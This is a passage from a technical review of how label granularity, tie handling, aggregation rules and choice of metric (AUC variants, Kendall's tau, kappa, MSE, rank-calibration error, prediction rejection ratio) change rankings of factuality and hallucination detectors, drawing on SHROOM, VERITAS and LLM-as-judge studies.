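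The new labels changed the ranking of the nine detectors tested. GPT-4 rose from third to first as its ROC AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained for the task, fell from second to eighth as its ROC AUC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80. These are older systems, and their scores matter here only as an example of how new labels can change a ranking.

If the old errors had been unrelated to the detectors' scores, correcting them should have moved every detector's result away from 0.5. Seven of the nine rose, but the two trained on labels from these datasets fell. Those two had probably learned some of the original annotators' habits, which helped them match the old test labels.

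The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The experts rechecked only texts on which the group of models disagreed with the old label, so every correction moved a label towards the models' answer. Any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators remained. This favours the models in the group, which included GPT-4, and perhaps others that resemble them.

### Hard and soft labels in the SHROOM competitions

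Organisers can keep the share of votes instead of choosing between aggregation rules. SHROOM scored detectors on accuracy against the majority ("hard") label and on Spearman correlation with the share of annotators who saw an unsupported claim (the "soft" label). The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 among teams without access to the generator and 0.95 among teams with access. Some teams still ranked very differently on the two measures. The table shows five teams without access, with ranks in brackets.

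| Team | Accuracy, majority label | Spearman correlation, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Halu-NLP | 0.847 (1) | 0.770 (1) |
| OPDAI | 0.836 (2) | 0.732 (6) |
| HaRMoNEE | 0.814 (10) | 0.626 (21) |
| Skoltech | 0.684 (32) | 0.674 (14) |
| CAISA | 0.677 (33) | −0.430 (41) |

The largest moves probably have little to do with majority rule. Skoltech ordered the texts fairly well but classified them worse than the organisers' baseline, which suggests a badly placed decision threshold. CAISA's classifications beat both random guessing and always answering "not a hallucination", so its negative correlation may mean it submitted its probabilities the wrong way round.

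Among the teams with access to the generator, HaRMoNEE came first on accuracy (0.813) but fifth on correlation (0.699). Halu-NLP had the highest correlation (0.715), and its accuracy was 0.007 lower than HaRMoNEE's. With about 1,500 test items, neither gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

Mickus and colleagues call the correlation a measure of calibration, but it checks only the order of the scores. A detector could give every text a probability below 0.05 and still correlate perfectly with the votes. Cross-entropy is stricter. Earlier competitions in the series that *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) continues, which concern annotator disagreement in general, used it to score soft labels. If a share $q$ of annotators object and the detector gives a probability $s$ of an error, the penalty is

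$$-\,q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

When two of five annotators object, the penalty reaches its minimum of 0.67 at $s=0.4$. A detector that assigns a 99% probability to an error receives a penalty of 2.77. But a soft label from five people is imprecise. If half of all readers would object, the share who object in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

#### From whole texts to characters

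The next edition, Mu-SHROOM, asked detectors to mark the hallucinated passages in answers written in 14 languages. At least three annotators marked each answer (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The hard label covered the characters that a majority had marked, and the soft label gave the share of annotators who had marked each character. The organisers again used Spearman correlation for the soft labels, and they used intersection over union for the hard labels. Intersection over union is the number of characters in both the detector's marking and the hard label, divided by the number in either.

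The 2026 edition, SHROOM-Visions, kept both measures but changed the cut so that a character counts as hallucinated if any annotator marked it. In a sample answer about a protest banner, all the annotators marked the word "smiley" and a third marked "contrasting". Both words count as hallucinated under the new rule, but only "smiley" would under a majority rule. The threshold for detectors also moved to zero, so any probability above zero counts as a flag. A detector that gives every character at least a 1% risk therefore flags the whole text, which lowers its overlap score even if its correlation is excellent.

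In practice, the two measures largely agreed across the 27 teams. TÜRKSAT did best on both in English, and vroom-vroom did best on both in French, Italian and Chinese. But when Vázquez and colleagues resampled the English test set, the leading team's 95% interval ran from first place to tenth on a third measure, which also requires the right type of error. Because ranks are this uncertain, a shared winner is weaker evidence that the two measures agree than it seems.

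### When one person would accept both answers

Even a soft label leaves out some of the disagreement. An annotator who thinks that "almost 3 hours" could reasonably pass or fail still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with "response sets", in which people select every answer they consider reasonable. The paper studies language models that rate other models' output, a group that includes many detectors.

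Two very different panels can produce the same forced votes.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "supported" is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only "unsupported" is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Forced vote for "supported", if people torn between the two split evenly | 60% | 60% |
| Would accept "supported" | 60% | 100% |
| Would accept "unsupported" | 40% | 80% |

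The first panel is divided, while most people in the second are undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced votes can't distinguish these cases unless the task has a separate option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that annotators must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Their experiments cover 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, and nine commercial language models acting as judges. For each measure of agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best and tested it on filtering out bad texts and estimating how common they are. Judges chosen using forced votes did up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the study, which used eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced votes at rating toxic comments. But its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than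 those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

This happens because judges and people resolve doubt differently. When both a judge and people find either answer reasonable, the judge may nearly always choose "unsupported" while people choose "supported". Their forced votes then conflict even though their assessments are identical. A judge can also match people's votes while assessing quite differently which answers are reasonable.

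These results depend on an assumption about how people would respond, because the datasets contained only forced human votes and Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured for the judges. When this chance was no more than about 0.2 to 0.3, judges selected using the best measure based on forced votes were nearly as good as those selected using response sets. That measure compares the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label.

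So the effect on factuality benchmarks depends on how often people find both labels reasonable, which probably varies by task. Few annotators would accept both labels for a wrong date, but many might accept both for a loose paraphrase. Collecting both kinds of answer for part of a dataset would help to measure this. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit of full response sets.

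A yes-or-no decision still needs a cut when annotators give response sets. In the second panel, everyone would accept passing the text, and 80% would also accept failing it. Guerdan and colleagues leave the choice of cut to whoever uses the judge. One user might run a content filter that blocks any text at least a fifth of annotators would accept failing, while another might block only texts that most annotators would accept failing.

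## How can detectors be compared without a cut?

Several measures compare a detector's scores directly with the grades, without a cut. Each still makes an assumption about the scale, and that assumption can also change which detector ranks first.

### Averaging over every pair of grades

ROC AUC at one cut counts only the pairs of texts that the cut separates. An all-pairs AUC counts every pair with different grades:

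$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} n_i\, n_j\, A_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} n_i\, n_j}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of texts at grade $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the level-pair AUC between a worse grade $i$ and a better grade $j$. The all-pairs AUC is the probability that the detector gives the worse of two differently graded texts the worse score, with a tie counting as one half. It assumes only that the grades are ordered, and also works for continuous labels such as percentages. In the first section's table of eight invented summaries, 24 pairs have different grades. The correctly ordered pairs, plus half the ties, total 19.5, so the detector's all-pairs AUC is 0.81.

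Medical researchers use this measure because many diseases come in stages. They call it the C index or, when they weight the pairs, the Obuchowski measure. Guéchot, in *Validation of the Enhanced Liver Fibrosis (ELF) score*, reports that a blood test for liver scarring had an AUC of 0.78, 0.82 or 0.85, depending on how severe the scarring had to be to count, and an Obuchowski measure of 0.81. *Performance of Biomarkers FibroTest, ActiTest, SteatoTest, and NashTest* uses the measure as its main outcome, partly because testing several cuts raises the risk of a chance finding.

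An average can still hide a reversal. In the earlier example, detector B scored higher at the strict cut and detector A at the lenient one. A has the higher all-pairs AUC, 0.813 against 0.78 for B, but its AUC for separating accurate from minor is 0.20 lower than B's. Someone who mainly needs to catch minor errors such as wrong dates would choose the worse detector if they looked only at the average.

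Publishing the level-pair AUCs next to the measure would remedy this. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC_CONTGOLD.FOR* (2004), a program for calculating the measure, can print them. But the program also gives half a point for every pair of texts with the same grade, while the formula above leaves those pairs out. With many texts spread equally over three grades, the program would give about 0.71 for A, 0.69 for B and only 0.83 for a perfect detector. Values from different programs may therefore not be comparable.

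Some versions give more weight to pairs that are further apart. Connoley, Patel and colleagues, in *The Enhanced Liver Fibrosis test maintains its diagnostic and prognostic performance*, set the penalty for misranking two patients at 0.17 if their scarring is one stage apart, rising to 1.00 for six stages. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, propose a similar measure, the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), which averages the ROC AUCs at all the possible cuts:

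$$\text{CPA} = \sum_c w_c\,\text{ROC AUC}(c)$$

The weight $w_c$ is proportional to the number of pairs that cut $c$ separates. This amounts to weighting each pair by the number of steps between its grades, because two texts three grades apart fall on opposite sides of three cuts.

The two cuts have equal weight for A and B, so CPA is 0.845 for A and 0.808 for B. Wang and Chang instead let researchers choose the weights, for example by ignoring cuts near the ends of the scale. This is useful if some cuts are implausible, but the choice can change which detector scores higher. B would score higher than A if the strict cut had more than two thirds of the weight.

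### Kendall's tau and tied grades

Kendall's tau also counts pairs. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the detector puts in the same order as the graders, and $D$ the number it puts in the opposite order. Let $T_h$ be the number of pairs tied only in the human grades, $T_m$ the number tied only in the detector's scores, and $T_{hm}$ the number tied in both. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = 2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} - 1$$

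Factuality grades contain many ties, and versions of tau differ in how they treat them. The most common version is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

The eight summaries have $C=19$, $D=4$, $T_h=4$, $T_m=1$ and $T_{hm}=0$, which gives a tau-b of 0.59.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue that a measure should reward correct ties. They study automatic scores for machine translation, where up to 53% of the pairs they compared had tied human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. They propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the automatic score either orders correctly or correctly ties:

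$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

The treatment of ties matters most when one grade is very common. Suppose 81.6% of summaries have the top grade, as in the SummEval labels in *TRUE*, and the rest are spread evenly over four lower grades. The table compares three hypothetical detectors. The first ranks every pair of differently graded summaries correctly and never gives two summaries the same score. The second gives a binary output and flags exactly the summaries below the top grade. The third gives every summary the same score.

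| Measure | Perfect order, no equal scores | Perfect yes-or-no flags | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs AUC | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.99 | undefined |
| Tau-b | 0.57 | 0.96 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The yes-or-no detector scores higher than the perfect order on three of the four measures, although it doesn't distinguish a small slip from a wholly invented summary. On pairwise accuracy, even the detector that does nothing does too. The perfect order does worse because it separates summaries that the graders considered equal.

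Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Someone who wants to know if one summary is better than another needs a detector that recognises ties. For flagging the worst summaries, the order among the flawless ones doesn't matter, so all-pairs AUC is the better choice. But on such data, about 92% of the pairs it counts include a top-graded summary, so it is close to the ROC AUC at the strict cut and contains little information about the lower grades. The graders used those grades so rarely that no measure can fix this.

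Deutsch and colleagues use "tie calibration" to reduce the unfairness to detectors with continuous scores. They treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, and choose the $\varepsilon$ that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. This helps the first detector only if it gives the flawless summaries similar scores. It also produces odd ties. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

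The best $\varepsilon$ also depends on the dataset. For the translation metric BLEURT-20, a value chosen on 2021 data changed pairwise accuracy on 2022 data by only about 2% for English to German. It transferred badly for Chinese to English, probably because 23% of pairs had tied human scores in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues therefore choose $\varepsilon$ on the test set, which they consider fair for comparing metrics.

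In their English to German data, a GPT-4 prompt that gives many equal scores ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b, 15th by an older version of tau that counts such ties as mistakes, and sixth by calibrated pairwise accuracy. Some of the advantage under tau-b came from missing values. The usual procedure calculates tau-b for each source sentence, then averages the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. MaTESe averaged 0.281 on the 773 sentences where its tau-b was defined, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296. Anyone who averages correlations over source articles should therefore check that every detector has a value for the same articles.

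### Correlation and the spacing of grades

Pearson correlation assumes that grades are equally spaced, and this assumption can determine which detector ranks higher. Suppose an accurate text counts as 0, a major error as 1 and a minor error as some value in between. The table gives the Pearson correlations for A and B, assuming the normally distributed scores from the earlier example.

| Value of a minor error | Detector A | Detector B |
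|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

B overtakes A once a minor error counts as about two thirds as bad as a major one. Setting this fraction to 0 would reproduce the lenient cut and setting it to 1 would reproduce the strict cut, so a binary label is an extreme choice of spacing between the grades. Since nobody knows the true spacing, it is reasonable to try several plausible values. If the same detector wins with all of them, the uncertainty about spacing doesn't affect the comparison.

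Spearman correlation also imposes a spacing on the grades, because it uses ranks, and the distance between two grades' average ranks depends on how common those grades are. In the SummEval-like data above, the gap in average rank between grades 5 and 4 is more than nine times the gap between any two neighbouring lower grades. Spearman therefore treats the step from 5 to 4 as by far the largest on the scale, whatever the annotators meant by it.

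Rank correlations are less sensitive than Pearson's to a few extreme texts. Suppose that a detector's scores have no relation to the grades for 97 texts out of 100, and that the other three have grades and detector scores that are both ten standard deviations worse than the average of the rest. The expected Pearson correlation is about 0.74 and the Spearman correlation about 0.09. Deutsch and colleagues give a smaller example in which adding one extreme point raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82.

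Pearson may still be appropriate here. If those three texts accuse innocent people of crimes, finding them may matter more than ordering the other 97. But a reader would wrongly take 0.74 to mean that the detector works across the whole scale. Recalculating the correlation without the few worst texts would show that it doesn't.

A coefficient's value is also hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient it is, because the same detector gets different values on different ones. For example, if grades and scores are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, Spearman is 0.48 and Kendall's tau is 0.33. Gneiting and Walz's formulas then give a CPA of 0.74 and an all-pairs AUC of 0.67.

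### Detectors that output grades

Some detectors, especially prompted language models, grade on the same scale as the annotators. A constant error in these grades does not affect correlation. For example, a detector that always grades one point lower than the annotators correlates perfectly with them, even though every grade is wrong.

Weighted kappa penalises this. Let $o_{ij}$ be the share of texts with human grade $i$ and detector grade $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be the share expected by chance if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each kept its own distribution. On a scale with $k$ grades,

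$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad v_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2$$

These are quadratic weights, which make an error of two grades four times as bad as an error of one. Linear weights make it twice as bad, and plain kappa treats all errors alike. The choice can make a large difference, as in these 100 invented summaries:

| Human grade | Detector: accurate | Detector: minor | Detector: major |
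|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| minor | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| major | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Unweighted kappa is 0.46, linearly weighted kappa is 0.56 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.66, so readers can't interpret a "weighted kappa" unless the paper names the weights. Kappa values from different datasets are also hard to compare, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how common each grade is.

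Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, use the distance between the two scores without a correction for chance. Their benchmark contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, many with images or videos. Each claim has an "integrity" score from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), where 0 means that there isn't enough information. Four language models read the fact-checkers' article and convert its verdict into scores, which are then averaged. The main measure is mean squared error:

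$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the reference score and $y_i$ is the system's score. Scoring a fully true claim as fully false gives a squared error of 4, while scoring it 0 gives a squared error of only 1. Rothermel and colleagues also report the mean absolute error, which doesn't square the distances, and accuracy after sorting the scores into bins. The benchmark's main measure needs no cut, but the three-class version of accuracy uses two, at −1/3 and 1/3.

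Which system is best depends on the measure. The two models in the table had no access to web search and were tested on claims from the first quarter of 2026. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.453 | 0.632 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.471 | 0.409 |
| Accuracy, three classes | 62.2% | 81.4% |
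| Accuracy, seven classes | 30.1% | 60.3% |

Claude had the lowest squared error of the eight models tested without search, but Gemini did best on the other three measures. With about 1,000 claims, the accuracy gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude probably gave more cautious scores. An answer of 0.3 for a true claim has a squared error of only 0.49, but it falls in the middle class and counts as wrong. A system that is exactly right on four of five claims and completely wrong on the other has 80% accuracy but a mean squared error of 0.8. With web search, Claude still led on squared error (0.183 to 0.275), while three-class accuracy was nearly tied (89.6% to 90.5%).

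Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. When people scored 204 of the claims, the benchmark's scores matched theirs 97.5% of the time with three classes and 69.1% with seven.

Rothermel and colleagues justify squared error by the practical harm of severe mistakes. This is a good reason to use it in fact-checking, but squaring still assumes that harm grows with the square of the error. It also requires the system's scores to be on the reference scale, which rules out most detectors based on word probabilities or internal activations unless someone first converts their scores.

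### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues designed rank-calibration error for detectors whose scores have different ranges. It starts from the idea that average quality should fall as the detector's uncertainty rises. If $U$ is the uncertainty of a random text and $q(u)$ is the average quality of texts with uncertainty $u$, the error is

$$\text{RCE} = E_U\left|\,P\big(q(U') \ge q(U)\big) - P(U' \le U)\,\right|$$

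where $U'$ is the uncertainty of a second random text. For an ideal detector, a text in the lowest 10% of uncertainty belongs to the 10% with the highest expected quality, so the two probabilities are equal and the error is zero.

To estimate it, researchers sort the texts by uncertainty, divide them into groups of equal size and average the grades in each group. They then compare each group's position by uncertainty with its position by quality. Here is an invented example with five groups:

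| Group, from least to most uncertain | Average grade | Share of other groups with lower uncertainty | Share of other groups with equal or better quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average difference, 0.10, is the estimated error. It comes entirely from groups 2 and 3, which are in the wrong order.

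Rank-calibration error ignores how far apart the group averages are. Groups 2 and 3 in the table differ by only 0.1 of a grade, but the error would be the same if they differed by a whole grade. A detector whose group averages fell from 4.52 to 4.48 would have an error of zero, the best possible, although it barely separates good texts from bad ones. In the two-detector example, average quality falls steadily as either detector's score rises, so both have an error of zero and the measure can't distinguish them.

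This measure is useful for checking whether higher scores consistently mean worse texts, but poor for choosing between detectors that pass. Huang and colleagues see its independence from the generator's overall performance as an advantage, but acknowledge that they haven't thoroughly analysed the estimate's statistical properties. Using more groups makes each group smaller, so the averages are noisier and can change order by chance.

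Comparisons made without a cut still depend on the source of the grades. For answers by Llama-2-chat to one set of search questions, negative log-likelihood had an error of 0.097 when the grades came from a measure of similarity in meaning, and 0.211 when they came from word overlap. Comparisons also depend on the dataset. When the grades came from one word-matching formula, negative log-likelihood had a much higher error than a detector based on disagreement between sampled answers on those search questions (0.209 against 0.044), but a much lower error on questions about given passages (0.064 against 0.292).

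### Prediction rejection ratio

A user of a detector may want to discard the riskiest texts and keep the rest. The prediction rejection ratio measures how much this improves the average grade of the texts that remain. To calculate it, researchers discard texts one at a time, starting with the worst detector score, and record the average grade of the remaining texts after each step. They compare the result with discarding texts at random and with discarding them in the ideal order, worst grade first.

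For the eight summaries, the first steps look like this:

| Texts discarded | Average grade, detector | Average grade, ideal order | Expected average, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.63 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 4.75 | 3.63 |

The detector first discards G (grade 2), then H (grade 1). After these two steps, the average matches that of the ideal order. The detector then discards C, a flawless summary, and the average falls. At the fourth step, E and F have equal scores, so the table gives the average of the two possible results.

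Let $Q$ be the average of a column over all the steps, from no texts discarded to only one left. Then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{Q_{\text{detector}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{ideal}}-Q_{\text{random}}} = \frac{4.38-3.63}{4.54-3.63} \approx 0.83$$

A ratio of 1 means the detector did as well as the ideal order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Huang and colleagues object to using the area under such a curve alone because it is high for any detector if nearly all the generator's answers are good. Subtracting the random result addresses this problem.

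The ratio uses average grades, so, like Pearson, it depends on the spacing between grades being meaningful. If almost every text has the top grade, the ideal order can hardly improve on a random one, and dividing by such a small difference makes the ratio unstable. The ratio also gives weight to steps that few users would take, such as discarding seven texts out of eight. Researchers can avoid this by stopping at a realistic share of discarded texts, but they have to choose and report that share.

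### How many errors will a filter miss?

None of these summary figures measures how many errors a filter will miss. An MSE of 0.04 on VERITAS could come from one completely reversed prediction in 100, or from 36 in 100 that are off by a third of a point, with the rest perfect in either case. A correlation is even harder to convert into a number of errors.

A count of flagged texts at each grade answers the question directly. Suppose that A and B each flag the 100 riskiest of 300 texts, with 100 texts at each grade and the same normally distributed scores as before. The expected numbers, rounded, are:

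| Grade | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | 8 | 6 |
| minor error | 15 | 36 |
| major error | 78 | 58 |

A misses 22 major errors and B misses 42, but B catches more than twice as many minor ones. The table shows this reversal, which the all-pairs AUC did not show, and it needs no label cut because it keeps the grades separate. It does require choosing how many texts to flag, which in practice depends on how many someone has time to check.

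## When is a binary label justified, and how should its cut be chosen?

Many uses of a factuality detector end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to publish a summary or keep a text in a training set. A binary label suits these uses because it records the correct decision for each text. *TRUE* gives this as a reason for its binary labels, noting that filtering out unfaithful text is a common practical aim.

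Binary labels also let researchers combine datasets whose annotators used different scales. *TRUE* covers summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, and most of its datasets had no finer labels in common. But "consistent" can mean something different in each dataset, as the conversion rules showed.

*TRUE* also argues that recall and precision are easier for a user to interpret than a correlation. This is a fair point, but it is about correlations across generators, which compare each generator's average score with its average human grade. The count of flagged texts at each grade, from the previous section, is just as easy to interpret and doesn't need a cut.

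*TRUE* also argues for coarse labels on the grounds that text generators other than machine translation systems were still at an early stage in 2022. Machine translation researchers adopted fine-grained labels only after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient. By the same reasoning, the case for coarse labels weakens as generators improve, because more of the remaining errors are likely to be small or debatable.

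### Does higher agreement justify merging grades?

People often defend binary labels by arguing that annotators agree on them more. Manakul and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.595 with three classes and 0.748 with two. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows any number of annotators, and report 0.58 with three classes and 0.679 with two.

FaithBench has three classes, "consistent or benign", "questionable" and "unwanted". Its two-class figure compares only the first and last, and the questionable cases seem to have been dropped, so the figures don't show the effect of merging classes. Dropping the benign cases as well raises alpha to 0.748. The annotators had also discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated. Before that discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

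Raw agreement is a poor guide to whether a binary label is justified or where to cut. Merging grades can never lower it, because two annotators who chose the same grade still agree afterwards, and with only one class they would agree on everything. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two annotators who each pass 90% of texts at random agree 82% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, make this criticism of studies that validate language models as judges by exact agreement.

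Kappa corrects for chance, so merging grades can lower it. Merging can also raise it, because plain kappa treats all disagreements alike and merging removes those between "minor" and "major". If the grades for the 100 invented summaries in the previous section came from two annotators instead of a person and a detector, plain kappa would be 0.46 on all three grades and 0.56 after merging the two flawed ones. Linearly weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements of one grade less than disagreements of two, would also be 0.56 on all three grades. Weighting therefore raises kappa as much as merging does here, while keeping the distinction between "minor" and "major".

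This is an instance of a general rule. Let $\kappa_c$ be the kappa after binarising at cut $c$, and $e_c$ the share of texts on which the annotators would disagree by chance at that cut. Then

$$\kappa_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\sum_c e_c\,\kappa_c}{\sum_c e_c}$$

Linearly weighted kappa is an average of the binary kappas at each cut. This is because the distance between two grades equals the number of cuts between them, so both the observed and the expected disagreement are sums over the cuts. Unless the binary kappas are all equal, at least one is higher than the weighted kappa for the full scale, and anyone who picks the cut with the highest kappa will seem to have improved the labels.

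The SelfCheckGPT figures also suggest that annotators could partly reproduce each other's severity grades. If the sentences graded by two people had the same mix of grades as the whole dataset, the two kappas imply that the annotators disagreed on about 27% of them. They disagreed about whether there was an error at all on 10%, and only about its severity on the other 17%. When both found an error, they therefore agreed on its severity about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.5 for severity, and other plausible mixes of grades give nearly the same value. The strict cut raises agreement on these sentences, but it also discards this partly reproducible distinction.

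Merging labels sometimes improves agreement very little. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, language models judged each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion nine times. Merging "contradicted" with "unsatisfied" raised Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two judges, only from 0.819 to 0.836.

### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

Researchers can ask annotators a yes-or-no question from the start instead of collecting grades and binarising them. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* recommends this to developers because it makes people decide instead of choosing a middle grade when they're unsure. It's also faster, since nobody has to debate whether a text is a 3 or a 4.

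The main difference between cutting grades afterwards and asking annotators for a yes or no is who sets the cut. Suppose three annotators read a summary that gives a 7 to 3 vote as 7 to 4, and all of them consider it a minor slip. On a five-point scale they might all give it a 4, and the researcher's cut would put all three judgements in the same class. Asked whether the summary is accurate, one might say yes and two no, because they differ on how much error "accurate" allows. A more specific question, such as whether any number differs from the source, would reduce this problem, but later users still couldn't move the cut, as they can with grades. Forcing a yes or no also hides an annotator's doubt, as the work on response sets showed.

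Yes-or-no questions work better on small units. AI Evals FAQ suggests checking whether each of five expected facts appears, so a text might score four out of five, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5. *Ask, Don't Judge* automates this idea by having a language model break each criterion into yes-or-no questions, answer them separately for each text and combine the answers into a score. The method matched or beat two established automatic graders, G-Eval and UniEval, on three datasets, and did especially well on factual consistency. Because its output is a graded score, these results support binary questions but not binary labels on whole texts.

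### Rating scales and best-worst ranking

Another alternative is to ask annotators to compare texts. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tested this on news summaries in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They took 100 articles from each of two datasets, with summaries from four generators, and had three crowd workers judge each summary. Workers either rated the summaries on a 5-point or 10-point scale, or picked the most and least consistent of the four, which is called best-worst scaling. In a fourth version, they also scored the gap between the best and the worst summary. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) say in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, an earlier study of sentiment, that best-worst scaling is efficient because two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons among four items.

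| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 10-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Alpha measures agreement on individual summaries. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the generators' scores from two separate groups of workers. Best-worst scaling did much better than ratings on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum, probably because the four generators' CNN/DailyMail summaries were similar, with average ratings between 3.86 and 4.02, and ranking forces workers to look for small differences. The split-half figures use only four generators, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks.

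A finer scale can lower exact agreement and still raise reliability. On CNN/DailyMail, workers gave differing ratings to 88% of summaries on the 5-point scale and 96% on the 10-point scale, yet alpha was higher on the 10-point scale. Someone who merges grades to improve reliability would expect the coarser scale to have the higher alpha.

However, ratings near a cut can be unreliable. When Tang, Fabbri and colleagues asked workers to rate summaries again a week later, ratings on the 5-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average, so many summaries next to the cut would have switched class. Workers also used different parts of the scale. When two workers rated the same CNN/DailyMail summaries, the overlap between their ranges of ratings averaged 67% of their combined range. A 3 from one worker may therefore mean the same as a 4 from another.

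Best-worst scaling avoids this problem, but it can't supply a binary label by itself, because the best of four bad summaries may still be unacceptable. The study didn't test yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show whether they would have been more reliable than ratings.

### How automated judges respond to the scale

Many detectors are language models prompted to act as judges, so the scale in the prompt affects their scores too. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models use several formats to judge the general quality of 15,406 chatbot responses. On a 0 to 100 scale, the models gave so few distinct scores most of the time that the scale was equivalent to one with only 7 to 12 equally common levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a 1 to 5 scale.

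With an accept-or-reject verdict, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, so picking the best response was mostly a matter of chance. This problem did not show in Kendall's tau-b, on which the binary format scored highest for two of the three judges. On tau-a, which gives no credit for ties, it scored lowest for two of the three. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people. Models trained on the responses selected under each format did about equally well, so the ties had no clear effect on the final result. Ties among accepted texts do no harm in a filter that only has to pass or block each text.

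A few more levels seem to help. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised the reliability of judges' coherence ratings for dialogue from 0.90 to 0.95, but moving to seven points gave no consistent gain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores of six models with those of 12 people on 150 items. The intraclass correlation, which falls when scores differ in level as well as when they differ in order, was 0.853 on a 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. On SummEval the figures were 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567, but with only 25 summaries these differences could be due to chance. Neither study tested a yes-or-no format.

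A cut doesn't carry over safely from one scale to another. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers, and divided each scale into equal thirds. About 20% of texts moved to a different third, and a detailed rubric made almost no difference. The share was 8% to 10% for sentiment and 29% to 40% for toxicity. The study didn't cover factuality, but it still gives a reason not to assume that a cut of 3.5 on a 1 to 5 scale is equivalent to 62.5 on a 0 to 100 scale.

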